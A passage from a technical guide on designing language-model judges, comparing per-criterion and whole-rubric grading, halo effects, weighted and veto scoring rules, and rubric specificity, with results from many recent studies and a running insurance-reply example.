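Although accuracy was similar in the two modes, Luna's verdict changed between them on 24.3% of pairs, DeepSeek's on 22.6% and Gemini's on 11.6%. Some of these changes were random. When Rao and Callison-Burch repeated the whole-rubric calls for about a tenth of the items, between 7.4% and 13.8% of verdicts changed. On those items, switching modes changed verdicts 3.5 to 10.3 percentage points more often than repeating the call did. The two modes ran eight days apart, so changes at the providers may explain part of that difference. A team that switches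 modes should still remeasure its judge's error rates, because the new mode may make different mistakes at the same overall accuracy.

Combining criteria in one call may work less well for long items. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, tested judges on 2,458 yes-or-no criteria with human labels. The items were research reports averaging about 7,100 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and records of coding agents' work averaging 49,400. They found that grading several criteria in one call saved effort but reduced accuracy. A criterion about an agent's use of tools may require the judge to check every tool call in the record, and a judge plausibly does this less thoroughly when it has a dozen other questions to answer.

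### Why five times the calls costs less than twice as much

In Rao and Callison-Burch's experiment, separate calls meant 4.9 times as many requests, but the bill rose far less:

| | Luna | Gemini | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate calls (5,003 requests) | $1.84 | $20.59 | $4.18 |
| Whole rubric (1,021 requests) | $1.01 | $11.52 | $3.40 |
| Cost ratio | 1.82 | 1.79 | 1.23 |

Most of the cost is for the judge's output, including its hidden reasoning. Whether it grades one criterion per call or all at once, the judge has to generate reasoning, a verdict and an explanation for each criterion. Grading the whole rubric at once reduced this output by only 29% to 34%.

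Total input fell more, to about a third. The drop was less than a factor of 4.9 because a whole-rubric prompt has longer instructions and contains every criterion, which makes it about 1.6 times as long as a per-criterion prompt.

Caching narrows the cost gap further for some models. Providers often charge less for the opening of a prompt if they have recently processed the same text. Every per-criterion prompt began with about 1,600 tokens of fixed instructions, and Luna's provider took about 80% of all input tokens from its cache. Without caching, Luna's cost ratio would have been 2.36. Gemini's ratio was 1.79 with no reported cached tokens, so caching is probably not the main reason costs rise so little.

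DeepSeek's ratio of 1.23 is probably too low to plan with. Rao and Callison-Burch reached the model through OpenRouter, which passes requests on to other companies and used a different mix of them for each of the two runs. At DeepSeek's list prices, the ratio would have been 1.56.

The ratio also depends on the number of criteria. For Gemini, it ranged from 1.33 on health advice, with two criteria per item, to 2.47 on whole dialogues, with ten.

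Separate calls add more cost when items are long. Luna's per-criterion prompts averaged about 2,400 tokens, of which the item and the criterion together took up only about 800. Judging a 49,400-token coding record on ten criteria in separate calls would require 494,000 input tokens for the record alone, and could cost several times as much as a single call. Caching could avoid much of the extra cost if the prompt put the record before the criterion. Rao and Callison-Burch's prompts put the criterion first, so the cache covered little beyond the instructions.

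However, separate calls lose fewer verdicts per failed request. Five failed whole-rubric requests to DeepSeek lost 24 verdicts, while nine failed per-criterion requests lost nine.

### Measuring halo in essay grades

Grades for grammar and argument should be correlated even without halo, because good writers tend to be good at several things. To measure halo, a researcher has to remove the part of the correlation that comes from real differences between the essays.

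Sunkavalli did this for 12 judges that graded Brazilian essays on five competencies in a single call. The method uses a many-facet Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing:

log(P_k / P_{k−1}) = θ − α − δ − ρ − τ_k

P_k is the probability that the essay gets level k, and P_{k−1} is the probability that it gets the level below. θ is the essay's quality, α is the judge's severity, and δ is the difficulty of the competency. The term ρ accounts for differences between repeated gradings, and τ_k accounts for how hard it is to reach level k.

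The fitted model predicts a grade for each competency, and the residual is the actual grade minus the prediction. For example, if the model predicts 120 points for both grammar and argument and the judge gives 160 for both, each residual is +40. When a judge's residuals keep moving together from essay to essay, something other than the essay's estimated quality and the judge's usual severity is affecting both grades. Sunkavalli standardised the residuals, correlated them for each of the ten pairs of competencies, and averaged the ten correlations. An average of 0 means no halo by this measure.

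The 12 judges' halo scores averaged 0.26 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. Sunkavalli first compared them with the scores of trained human raters who had graded two sets of English essays. Sunkavalli had chosen this comparison before computing any judge's residuals. The human raters' halo scores were between 0.00 and 0.07 on one set and 0.26 on the other, so the judges appeared to have more halo than people overall.

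That result didn't survive a fairer comparison. Sunkavalli had the judges grade the same English essays on the same traits as the human raters, then fitted one model to all of the grades in each set:

| | Judges' range | Judges' median | Two human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| First English set | 0.07–0.36 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Second English set | 0.27–0.58 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

Now most judges had less halo than either human rater. The humans' halo figures also rose sharply, although their grades hadn't changed, because the model now estimated each essay's quality from the judges' grades as well. Halo figures from different studies therefore can't be compared directly. Sunkavalli considers it unresolved whether judges have more halo than trained people, and notes that the second comparison came only after the first result was known.

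The separate-call test avoids most of this difficulty because it compares each judge with itself. Six cheap models graded 125 of the Brazilian essays again, one competency per call, in 3,750 calls. Their median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six models improved. Sunkavalli added this experiment after the planned study and calls it exploratory. It also limited replies to 100 tokens, too few for the judges to write out their reasoning before grading, so the reduction may be different for judges that do.

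### When two criteria favour different answers

Halo does the most harm when an answer is good in one respect and bad in another. *Multi-Crit* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built around such cases. Each item has a question about an image and two responses, and the judge must choose the better response on each criterion. Three doctoral students from a group of nine labelled each item, one criterion at a time. The final set has 425 items and 1,425 labels, and in 315 items at least two criteria favour different responses.

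The benchmark has three measures besides ordinary accuracy. Pluralistic accuracy is the share of items on which the judge gets every criterion right. Among items with conflicting criteria, trade-off sensitivity is the share where the judge favours different responses for at least one conflicting pair. The conflict matching rate is the share of conflicting pairs on which the judge gets both criteria right.

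Suppose people prefer response A for completeness, B for factual accuracy and A for clarity. Factual accuracy then conflicts with each of the other two criteria, which makes two conflicting pairs. Three judges might answer as follows:

| Judge's choices, in that order | Criteria right | Sees a conflict? | Conflicts matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A, A | 2 of 3 | No | 0 of 2 |
| A, B, B | 2 of 3 | Yes | 1 of 2 |
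| B, A, B | 0 of 3 | Yes | 0 of 2 |

The judge that always chooses A is as accurate as the one that answers A, B, B, but it misses the conflict between criteria. The judge that answers B, A, B counts as sensitive to the trade-off despite being wrong about every criterion. A team should therefore measure accuracy alongside sensitivity.

Xiong and colleagues gave four models the criteria separately and then all together. The joint prompt told the judge to treat each criterion independently. These are the results in per cent, where open-ended tasks include describing images and reasoning tasks have answers that can be checked:

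| Judge and task | Accuracy, separate | Accuracy, together | Sensitivity, separate | Sensitivity, together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, open-ended | 69.6 | 64.9 | 66.0 | 38.8 |
| GPT-5, open-ended | 68.5 | 70.4 | 62.6 | 60.7 |
| o4-mini, open-ended | 69.7 | 68.8 | 64.6 | 58.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, open-ended | 63.7 | 67.1 | 66.5 | 62.6 |
| GPT-4o, reasoning | 69.8 | 63.2 | 84.4 | 58.7 |
| GPT-5, reasoning | 77.4 | 79.6 | 78.9 | 82.6 |
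| o4-mini, reasoning | 80.9 | 75.6 | 83.5 | 77.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, reasoning | 73.1 | 71.0 | 75.9 | 56.9 |

Sensitivity fell in seven of the eight cases when the judge saw the criteria together, even though it was instructed to treat them independently. Accuracy fell in only five. GPT-4o, the oldest of the four models, lost the most, while GPT-5 became more accurate on both kinds of task. Newer models may cope better with a whole rubric, but four models, all since replaced, are too few to establish a trend. Some of the changes are also small. A two-point change on the reasoning tasks is about nine of 425 verdicts.

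A judge that sees several criteria together can count a fault under the wrong one, as o4-mini did in one case. A user asked for a man's hairstyle and for his age as a single ten-year bracket. One response put him in his 30s but invented details about old-fashioned clothes. The other invented nothing, but it gave his age as "late 30s to early 40s". People preferred the first response for completeness and the second for factual accuracy, and o4-mini agreed when it saw the criteria separately. When it saw them together, it also counted the age range as a factual fault and chose the first response on both criteria.

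Xiong and colleagues deliberately kept difficult items with conflicting criteria, which probably helps explain why joint grading did more harm there than in Rao and Callison-Burch's panels. On ordinary traffic, an answer that is good in one respect is often good in others, so a judge that lets one grade influence another will often still be right.

### Less halo, but not always more accuracy

Halo can even make a judge right more often, as a made-up case shows. Suppose the insurer's experts give accuracy and completeness the same verdict on 900 of 1,000 replies and different verdicts on the other 100. A narrow judge for completeness is right 85% of the time in both groups, so it gets 850 replies right. Another judge is right about accuracy 95% of the time in both groups and copies that verdict for completeness. It gets completeness right on 855 of the 900 replies and 5 of the 100, or 860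 in total.

The copying judge shows the largest possible halo effect, yet it scores one point higher than the narrow judge on completeness. But on the 100 replies where the two dimensions differ, the copying judge is right 5 times and the narrow judge 85 times. Those replies include the MRI reply, which is accurate but incomplete.

Human labels can contain halo too. In Sunkavalli's Brazilian data, the human scores had a halo of 0.48, more than all but one of the 12 judges had. A judge that separates the competencies better than the people did may therefore agree less with the human scores. Among those judges, halo was a poor predictor of agreement with people. Nova 2 Lite had the most halo (0.49) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had among the least (0.15), but their total scores correlated almost equally with the human totals (0.50 and 0.51).

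Whether halo matters depends on how the team uses the grades. If the insurer only needs an overall pass or fail before a release, one call is a sensible default for short replies, provided it does as well as separate calls on the held-out test set. Separate grades matter more when the team uses them to decide what to fix. Engineers might respond to a low completeness grade by giving the assistant the approval rules, and to a low accuracy grade by looking for false statements. If the missing rule also lowers the accuracy grade, they could spend a week looking for errors that aren't there.

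A team that needs a diagnosis should therefore test the two modes on the full test set and separately on held-out replies where the experts' grades differ between dimensions. If the scores are graded, the team can subtract each reply's completeness grade from its accuracy grade and compare the experts' difference with the judge's. Equal harshness on both dimensions cancels out in the subtraction, but a judge that always gives both dimensions the same grade will show a difference of zero for every reply. The experts also need to grade one dimension at a time, or a halo effect in their own grades will hide the judge's.

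The profile of a single reply is unreliable even when each criterion gets its own call. On the open-ended tasks in Multi-Crit, the best judge got every criterion right for only 33% of items, even with one criterion per call. The figure is low mostly because the judge has to get several criteria right at once. The items have about 3.3 criteria each, and a judge that is right 70% of the time on each one, with unrelated errors, would get them all right about 30% of the time. The insurer would do better to look for weaknesses that recur over hundreds of replies than to rely on the three grades for any one of them.

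## Building one overall score from narrower checks

Experts often give a reply only one grade. A reviewer at the insurer reads the MRI reply and fails it, without recording separate verdicts on accuracy, completeness and tone. The team can still have its judge grade replies using narrower checks, but it has no expert labels for those checks and has to choose a rule for combining them. Even if the judge gets every check right, a bad rule can produce the wrong grade.

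### Averages, weights and vetoes

The team first needs a list of checks. It can break the rubric into smaller criteria, as in *HD-Eval* (2024), where a language model helps to draft them. It can also derive the checks from a reference answer or from the judge's past mistakes. The judge then grades the reply on each check, and a formula combines the results. *AsymmetryZero* (2026) uses a weighted sum. If vᵢ is 1 when the reply passes check i and 0 when it fails, and wᵢ is the weight of that check, the score is

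S = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

and the reply passes if S reaches a pass mark, τ.

Suppose the insurer uses five checks and a pass mark of 0.7. The MRI reply states the network rule and the costs, is polite and is easy to read, but leaves out prior approval. Another reply states all three conditions but is curt and badly laid out. The experts fail the MRI reply and pass the curt one. The rules compare as follows:

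| | MRI reply | Curt reply |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' grade | Fail | Pass |
| Plain average | 0.80, pass | 0.60, fail |
| Weighted average | 0.60, fail | 0.80, pass |
| Plain average with a veto on approval | 0, fail | 0.60, fail |

The plain average misgrades both replies because it gives approval the same weight as layout. The weighted average gives approval 0.4, the network rule and the costs 0.2 each, and politeness and layout 0.1 each, which corrects both grades. A veto is a check whose failure overrides all the others. It rejects the dangerous reply but doesn't correct the curt one's grade, so a team may need both weights and vetoes.

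Weights alone can't make many checks essential. If the weights add up to 1, a reply that fails only check i scores 1 − wᵢ, which falls below the pass mark τ only if wᵢ is greater than 1 − τ. With a pass mark of 0.7, each essential check needs a weight above 0.3, so there is room for only three. The insurer could fit in a fourth by raising the pass mark to 0.8, but that would leave less than 0.2 of the weight for all the other checks.

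A team can set weights by hand or fit them to data. To fit them, it runs the checks on replies that experts have graded overall, then uses a program to find the weights that bring the combined scores closest to the experts' grades. Fitted weights are unreliable for rare failures. If only three of the graded replies leave out approval, the data contain almost no information about how much approval matters. Fitted weights also depend on how well the judge performs each check. If the judge is good at spotting rudeness but bad at spotting missing conditions, fitting will shift weight towards politeness, whatever the experts care about.

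In *Structured Multi-Criteria Evaluation of Large Language Models with Fuzzy Analytic Hierarchy Process*, He, Smirnov and colleagues (2026) weight the criteria without needing graded replies. The judge model compares the criteria in pairs and rates, on a scale of 1 to 9, how much more important one is than the other. The weights are calculated from all the ratings together, so they reflect the judge model's priorities, which may differ from the experts'.

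### How benchmarks use vetoes

Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, use two strengths of veto to grade changes to software. If a change fails a "gate", such as leaving the project's own tests untouched, it scores 0. If it fails a "blocker", a property its author considers essential, its score can't rise above a cap κ, for example 0.60:

- any gate fails: score = 0
- a blocker fails: score = min(S, κ)
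- otherwise: score = S

They kept partial credit because a strict pass-or-fail score would have hidden real differences. Four of the seven models they tested earned full credit on only 1.0% to 3.8% of runs, but their scores with partial credit ranged from 32.2% to 40.0%. Without the blockers, though, a change that lacked an essential property could still have earned a high overall score by doing well on everything else.

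A milder option is to subtract points for faults. *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (2026) gives faults negative weights, so an answer that earns 50 of 60 possible units and loses 30 for a fault scores 33.3 out of 100. Enough good points can still outweigh a large penalty. *InvisibleBench* (2025), which tests AI for family caregivers, prevents this with automatic failures that override every numerical score.

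*ADMITBench* (2026), which covers industrial advice, assigns no overall score to an answer that fails a hard gate. If a team copies this and averages only the answers that have scores, an assistant that breaks a rule in half of its replies may rank above one that never does. *MoveBench* (2026), a health-coaching benchmark with a safety override, recommends reporting the override rate separately.

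Vetoes also make the judge's false alarms more harmful. Suppose the insurer has ten veto checks and the judge wrongly fails 3% of good replies on each one. If the errors are independent, 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or 26%, of good replies will fail. In an average, one such error would lower a reply's score by only a fraction of a point. ExpertCrowd-SWE mostly avoids the problem because code performs nearly all of its checks, and those judged by language models carry less than 1% of the total weight. A team that has to use a judge for a veto could adopt MagicSchool's rule and fail a reply only when every repeated run fails it.

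### RAND's comparison

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study, tested whether building a grade from parts is better than asking for the grade directly. The study used four sets of expert-graded items: 235 school essays, 596 responses to harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark, 48 answers to biology questions, and records of AI agents trying to order DNA. Five models served as judges.

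In the simplest of the five methods, the judge gave a grade from a single prompt containing the experts' rubric. In the second, used for essays and HarmBench, the model o4-mini broke the rubric into criteria and subcriteria, and a weight was fitted to each. The third was used for the two biology sets, where an answer has to contain specific elements. The judge checked for one element per call, and the yes answers were added up. In the fourth, a model rewrote the rubric, and in the fifth, an optimiser tuned the prompt. Neither reliably helped, and the rewritten rubric raised every judge's error on HarmBench above 0.43.

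Error here is mean absolute error as a share of the scale. On HarmBench's scale of 0 to 3, an error of 0.098 is about 0.3 of a point. These are the errors for a single rubric and for weighted criteria:

| Judge | Essays, one rubric | Essays, weighted criteria | HarmBench, one rubric | HarmBench, weighted criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.134 | 0.136 | 0.098 | 0.235 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.128 | 0.142 | 0.114 | 0.218 |
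| GPT-4o | 0.119 | 0.155 | 0.105 | 0.196 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.129 | 0.167 | 0.146 | 0.251 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.136 | 0.180 | 0.133 | 0.387 |

The single rubric had the lower error in all ten comparisons, although GPT-4.1's result on essays was practically a tie. The single rubric's advantage was much larger on HarmBench, and averaging may be part of the reason. A response that refuses a harmful request should score 0 regardless of its other qualities, and one that fully complies should score 3, but a weighted average of nine subcriteria will often fall between the two.

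Asking about one element at a time gave mixed results:

| Judge | Biology answers, one rubric | Biology answers, item by item | DNA orders, one rubric | DNA orders, item by item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.120 | 0.144 | 0.038 | 0.086 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.152 | 0.136 | 0.041 | 0.086 |
| GPT-4o | 0.131 | 0.146 | 0.045 | 0.076 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.175 | 0.148 | 0.105 | 0.131 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.263 | 0.155 | 0.060 | 0.081 |

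On the biology answers, item-by-item grading improved the three smaller judges and made the two larger ones worse. With only 48 answers, Haiku's improvement is the only change that is probably more than noise. Dev and colleagues suggest that small models struggle to handle many criteria in one prompt. But on the DNA orders, item-by-item grading was worse for all five judges, including the small ones, so that can't be the full explanation.

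The study is weaker evidence against weighted criteria than the first table suggests. Dev and colleagues fitted the weights on 85 synthetic samples. GPT-4.1 wrote each response to match a target score, and they kept the response only if o4-mini gave it the same score. The weights therefore reflect how two models score responses, and Dev and colleagues suspect that the method overfitted to this data. Weights fitted to 85 real expert grades might have done better. The judge models are also old, and the study left out reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Still, a team with few expert grades is in much the same position as RAND was, and a single rubric is its sensible default.

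### Checking the reply's claims or the reference's

In *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, Zhang (2026) broke up the texts, whereas RAND broke up the rubric. The judge received a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and decided whether the reference supported the candidate fully, partially or not at all. A correct answer that left out part of the reference counted as partially supported.

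Zhang compared four prompts, each used in a single call. One had the judge list the candidate's claims and look for each in the reference. Another had it list the reference's claims and look for each in the candidate. A third did both, and a holistic prompt gave the judge a short rubric and told it not to break up the answer. One of the three test sets was ASQA, whose questions are ambiguous and have several correct answers. For each of 200 questions, Zhang used an exact copy of the reference as the complete answer and half of the reference's short answers as the incomplete one. Accuracy on ASQA, in per cent, was:

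| Judge | Candidate's claims | Holistic | Reference's claims | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 77.8 | 85.0 | 97.5 | 90.0 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 71.5 | 81.0 | not run | not run |
| GPT-4.1 | 56.5 | 72.0 | 93.3 | 80.3 |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 55.0 | 69.8 | 86.8 | 75.5 |

Checking the candidate's claims was 7 to 16 points less accurate than the holistic prompt, while checking the reference's claims was 12.5 to 21 points more accurate.

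A judge that lists the MRI reply's claims finds three (the network, the $500 and the 80%), confirms them all in the reference and passes the reply. It never checks for approval because the reply doesn't mention it. A judge that lists the reference's claims finds four, looks for each in the reply and finds that approval is missing. On ASQA, GPT-4.1 recognised 16% of the incomplete answers when it listed the answer's claims and 87% when it listed the reference's.

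Adding a reminder to consider completeness to the candidate-side prompt didn't help. On a sample of 50 answers, Opus 4.6 scored 78% with each of three versions of that prompt, including the one with the reminder. It scored 88% to 94% with three versions of the holistic prompt. Checking the reference's claims used 28% to 29% more tokens than the holistic prompt, a moderate increase for the gain.

The reference-side prompt has the opposite weakness, because it doesn't cover anything the candidate adds. If the MRI reply covered all four points and also promised a free taxi to the clinic, this judge could pass it. On questions about common misconceptions, where the wrong answers contradict the reference, checking the candidate's claims was 0.5 to 3.3 points more accurate than the holistic prompt. On ASQA, doing both checks in one call was less accurate than checking the reference's claims alone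 and used more tokens.

The ranking also depends on how strict the labels are. Zhang labelled 60 of the answers and disagreed with the original labels on nine, all of them incomplete ASQA answers that Zhang considered good enough. One gave the date the states ratified the US constitutional amendment abolishing slavery, but not the date Congress passed it. The order reversed under Zhang's labels. Checking the candidate's claims got 54 or 55 of the 60 right, the holistic prompt 52 or 53, and checking the reference's claims 50 to 52. These differences are tiny and come from one person's labels, but the order clearly reversed because a judge that is better at noticing omissions is marked wrong more often when the labels accept incomplete answers.

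The insurer's strict coverage check can fail good replies if the reference answer contains more than a reply needs. For example, if the reference gives the clinics' opening hours, the check will fail replies that leave them out. Something similar happened when Zhang had two models write new answers to 50 ASQA questions. The reference-side judges accepted only 16% to 38% of the full answers as complete, though some of those answers probably did leave something out.

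### DeCE and required information

Yu, Seedat and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pointwise Scores*, deal with this problem by dividing each reference answer into required and merely helpful information. Their method, DeCE, grades answers to legal questions. The judge turns the required information into a list of criteria and calculates recall, the share that the answer meets. Separately, it lists the answer's claims and calculates precision, the share that the whole reference supports. A formula that gives recall more weight combines precision, P, and recall, R:

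F₂ = 5PR / (4P + R)

DeCE's F₂ correlated at 0.78 with scores from four legal experts. A judge that gave one overall score correlated at 0.35, even though it used the same model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and also had the reference.

The comparison favours DeCE because the experts graded the 100 answers on recall and precision rather than overall, and Yu and colleagues combined those grades with the same formula they used for DeCE's. The result shows that DeCE can reproduce experts' recall and precision grades, but not that combining them gives the overall grade an expert would choose. Yu and colleagues also chose F₂ partly because DeCE's recall agreed with the experts better than its precision did (0.80 against 0.69). Only one expert graded each answer, so the study can't show how well the experts agreed with one another.

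Two other methods in the study, GPTScore and G-Eval, also graded precision and recall separately, with the same model and references as DeCE, but reached only 0.48 and 0.42. Splitting the grade achieved much less by itself, so most of DeCE's lead over the single score probably comes from writing specific criteria for each question. Experts reviewed all 979 criteria the model had written and modified about 12% of them.

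DeCE would still score the MRI reply too high. All three of its claims are correct and it covers three of the four required points, so P is 1, R is 0.75 and F₂ is 0.79. *Judge Like Human Examiners* (2026) weights omissions by importance. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026), a later report from the company behind DeCE, suggests grading reference content as must-have, should-have or nice-to-have. Either method would lower the reply's score, but only a veto would guarantee a fail.

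### Two more methods that combine narrow checks

In *Criteria-Based LLM Relevance Judgments*, Farzi and Dietz (2025) used a small model, Llama 3 8B, to grade how relevant a passage is to a search query. The model scored each passage from 0 to 3 on exactness, coverage, topicality and contextual fit, using a separate call for each. A fifth call turned the four scores into an overall label. Ranking search systems by these labels gave a correlation of 0.99 with the ranking based on human labels, the best in a 2024 competition.

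The labels for individual passages were much worse. Only 39% matched the human label exactly, and 23% were at least two levels off, nearly always because the judge was too lenient. If a judge is equally lenient towards every system, it can still rank them correctly. An insurer could perhaps use such a judge to compare versions of its assistant, but not to decide whether a particular reply is safe to send.

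The four criteria may not have helped even with the ranking. Topicality alone did just as well on the competition data, and a single-prompt method with the same model reached 0.989. In a speed test, the four-criterion method took 5.4 times as long as the single-prompt method.

Farzi and Dietz also tried adding up the four scores and labelling a passage 2, "highly relevant", if the total was 7 to 9. A passage that scored 0 on exactness and 3 on everything else would total 9 and get that label without answering the question. The fifth call didn't fully solve this problem either. Many of the passages it wrongly labelled 2 were roughly on topic but left out important details of the query.

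In *SESSE* (Lee, Delgeanu and Youssef, 2026), the judge learned its criteria from its own mistakes. It first chose the better response in each of 1,985 labelled pairs. For the pairs it got wrong, it wrote questions of the form "if this condition applies, which response is better in this respect?" Software sorted the questions into up to 25 groups. For a new pair, the judge picked the relevant groups, answered their questions separately, and chose the response with more votes.

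On 1,000 new pairs, leaving out ties, Gemini 2.5 Flash was right 93.3% of the time with this method and 94.5% with a single overall verdict, a difference that chance could explain. Two weaker judges did significantly worse with the questions. Flash Lite fell from 88.0% to 82.0%, and Qwen2-VL-7B from 69.8% to 66.3%. Gemini 2.5 Flash's average also combines large changes in both directions. Its accuracy rose from 75.9% to 91.5% on requests that a model should refuse, but fell by about a quarter on harmless requests that sound dangerous.

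SESSE may be more useful for finding doubtful verdicts than for replacing them. When Gemini 2.5 Flash's votes tied, its single overall verdict was right only 69.5% of the time, so a team could send those pairs to a person. The most thorough version of the method needs about 282 calls per pair, although Gemini did as well with a fifth of the questions.

### What could reconcile the results

Part of the disagreement comes from the labels. Splitting the grade worked best where the label combined several parts. DeCE's experts had graded recall and precision separately, and Zhang's incomplete answers lacked half of a list. Splitting worked worst on HarmBench, where one fact largely settles the grade. A team can tell which case applies by asking its experts how they reach a verdict.

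The source of the checks also matters. RAND's subcriteria were the same for every essay, while DeCE's came from the reference answer to each question. In *DEER* (2025), a benchmark for research reports, the judges' correlation with experts fell when the rubric was split into many fine items, and was highest when the judges also had expert guidance for the particular task. In *SCAN* (2025), splitting the grade into separate metrics raised DeepSeek-R1's accuracy from 56.9% to 61.3%. Comparing answers from different models and adding baseline answers produced a larger gain, to 69.6%.

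The evidence on weak judges is mixed. He et al. found that weighted criteria raised a small model's accuracy from 69.8% to 75.4%, but did not raise their strongest judge above the 87.4% it scored directly. RAND's biology answers fit this pattern, but its DNA orders and SESSE don't. Short questions may be easier for a weak judge, but answering several of them gives it more chances to make a mistake.

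A team can use both an overall verdict and narrower checks. When He and colleagues combined the small model's direct score with its weighted-criteria score, accuracy was 77.6%, higher than with either score alone. The insurer could keep one overall judge that uses the experts' rubric and add a coverage check for the conditions a reply must state.

The team can use its development set to decide which conditions deserve a veto. If the experts failed 38 of 40 replies that didn't mention approval but only 15 of 40 curt ones, omitting approval is a good candidate for a veto, and curtness should have a small weight. The two replies that passed without mentioning approval are worth reading before the team makes the rule absolute, since those customers' plans may not require approval.

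## How specific the rubric should be

A rule that every reply must mention prior approval would be wrong for customers whose plans don't require it. The insurer could build a separate judge for each kind of plan, or it could keep one judge and give it different criteria for different replies. The model, instructions and settings would stay the same, and the insurer would supply the criteria with each reply, as it would a reference answer. A more specific rubric is therefore the main alternative to adding judges.

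### Five levels of detail

The insurer could write its completeness criterion for the MRI reply in at least five ways:

| Level | What the judge receives |
|---|---|
| Bare instruction | Rate the quality of this reply from 1 to 5. |
| Named dimension | Rate the completeness of this reply from 1 to 5. |
| Described score levels | Completeness. 5: the reply states every condition the customer must meet. 3: it leaves out a minor condition. 1: it leaves out a condition that could cost the customer the whole bill. |
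| Rules for a topic | A reply about medical cover must state the network rule, the customer's share of the cost, and whether the insurer must approve the treatment first. |
| Criterion for one item | The reply states that the insurer must approve the knee MRI before the scan. |

Given only the bare instruction, a judge may reward the MRI reply for being clear and polite. Naming completeness directs the judge to the right quality, and the score levels show how much an omission should lower the score. But a judge that hasn't been given the approval rule can still give the reply a 5.

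The topic rule makes the judge look for a statement about approval, but it also fails a reply about a routine check-up for not mentioning approval when none is needed. The item criterion avoids this problem, and a judge can apply it without knowing anything about insurance.

Graders often mix general and specific criteria. *ExpertLongBench* (2025) notes that the rubrics teachers show their students tend to be too general for careful marking, so teachers add private criteria for each assignment. *Health-SCORE* (2026), by contrast, groups criteria that physicians wrote for individual conversations and condenses them into 29 shared ones.

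### Describing the scale adds little

Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluator*, tested the more general levels. On eight datasets of summaries, stories, conversations and reasoning problems, they gave judges a bare instruction, then the name of a quality, then its definition with a description of each score. They took the definitions and descriptions from the guidelines written for the human graders. The judges' scores correlated with human scores as follows:

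| Judge | Bare instruction | Named quality | Described score levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| Mistral | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.31 |

Naming the quality helped every judge except Mistral. Adding descriptions of the score levels made almost no difference to the two OpenAI models and made Phi-3 worse. Only the two small models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral, gained much from the descriptions.

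The descriptions may have helped so little because a capable model could have guessed them. One, for example, gives a story 4 out of 5 for logic if it largely makes sense apart from one or two things. The descriptions helped more when the quality was unusual or the task was harder. On one set of stories, the average correlation rose from 0.27 to 0.34, and on reasoning problems it rose from 0.35 to 0.39. All of these models are old, and newer ones probably need such descriptions even less, except for criteria they can't guess, such as an insurer's approval rule.

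Research on essay marking has found similar results. In *Do We Need a Detailed Rubric for Automated Essay Scoring* (2025), three of four models scored essays about as well with a simplified rubric as with a detailed one, and the fourth, Gemini 1.5 Flash, did worse with the detailed one.

More detailed instructions seem to make judges steadier. Choi and colleagues had seven judges grade chatbot conversations with a short prompt and a detailed one, and measured how much the grading varied when each prompt's wording changed slightly. The average fell from a little over 0.2 with the short prompt to 0.16 with the detailed one, which is still above the acceptable range of less than 0.10.

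They also measured how well each judge's scores told the answers apart. From the scores, a statistical model estimates each answer's quality, θ, and the uncertainty of that estimate, σ. Reliability is then

ρ = (variance of the estimates of θ) / (variance of the estimates of θ + average σ²)

A ρ of 0.7 means that about 70% of the variation reflects differences between answers and the rest is measurement error. Across all seven judges and five qualities, ρ averaged 0.71 with either prompt. Replacing the three-point scale with a five-point one had a much larger effect, raising ρ to at least 0.90 on each of the three qualities Choi and colleagues tried it on. This doesn't prove that the judging improved, because a longer scale lets a judge record finer differences whether or not people would agree with them.

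If the insurer's staff often edit the judge's prompt, they have a good reason to include detailed instructions, because small edits will then change the scores less.

### Criteria written for one item

*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) shows how experts can write criteria for individual items. The team recruited 182 professionals in law and finance, who wrote 1,100 tasks based on their own work. Each task has 10 to 30 criteria with weights from −10 to 10. Each criterion has to cover one point, have a yes-or-no answer, and contain all the information a grader needs. A second expert reviewed each task, and an independent expert later agreed that 93.9% of the criteria were valid.

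To choose a judge, Akyürek and colleagues had two experts and three models grade answers to 101 of the tasks, criterion by criterion. The two experts agreed with each other with a kappa of 0.59. Agreement with the experts was 0.60 for both GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, and 0.54 for Claude Haiku 4.5. So one judge, using criteria written for each task, could grade both law and finance about as consistently as a second expert. These figures combine the two fields, so agreement could be lower in one of them.

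The experts' own kappa is surprisingly low for yes-or-no criteria that nearly all of them accepted as valid. It falls just short of the 0.61 that Chrome for Developers asks teams to reach before building a judge. People can agree that an answer should explain a tax risk and still disagree about whether a particular paragraph does.

PRBench didn't compare its criteria with a more general rubric. *RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026) compared question-specific criteria with broader ones on health questions from OpenAI's HealthBench. The judges, Alibaba's Qwen models, had to score a physician's answer above a bad one using no rubric, five broad dimensions, 37 criteria shared between questions, or criteria that physicians had written for the particular question. The question-specific criteria gave the highest accuracy. The judges often decided that both answers met the broader criteria, which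 produced ties.

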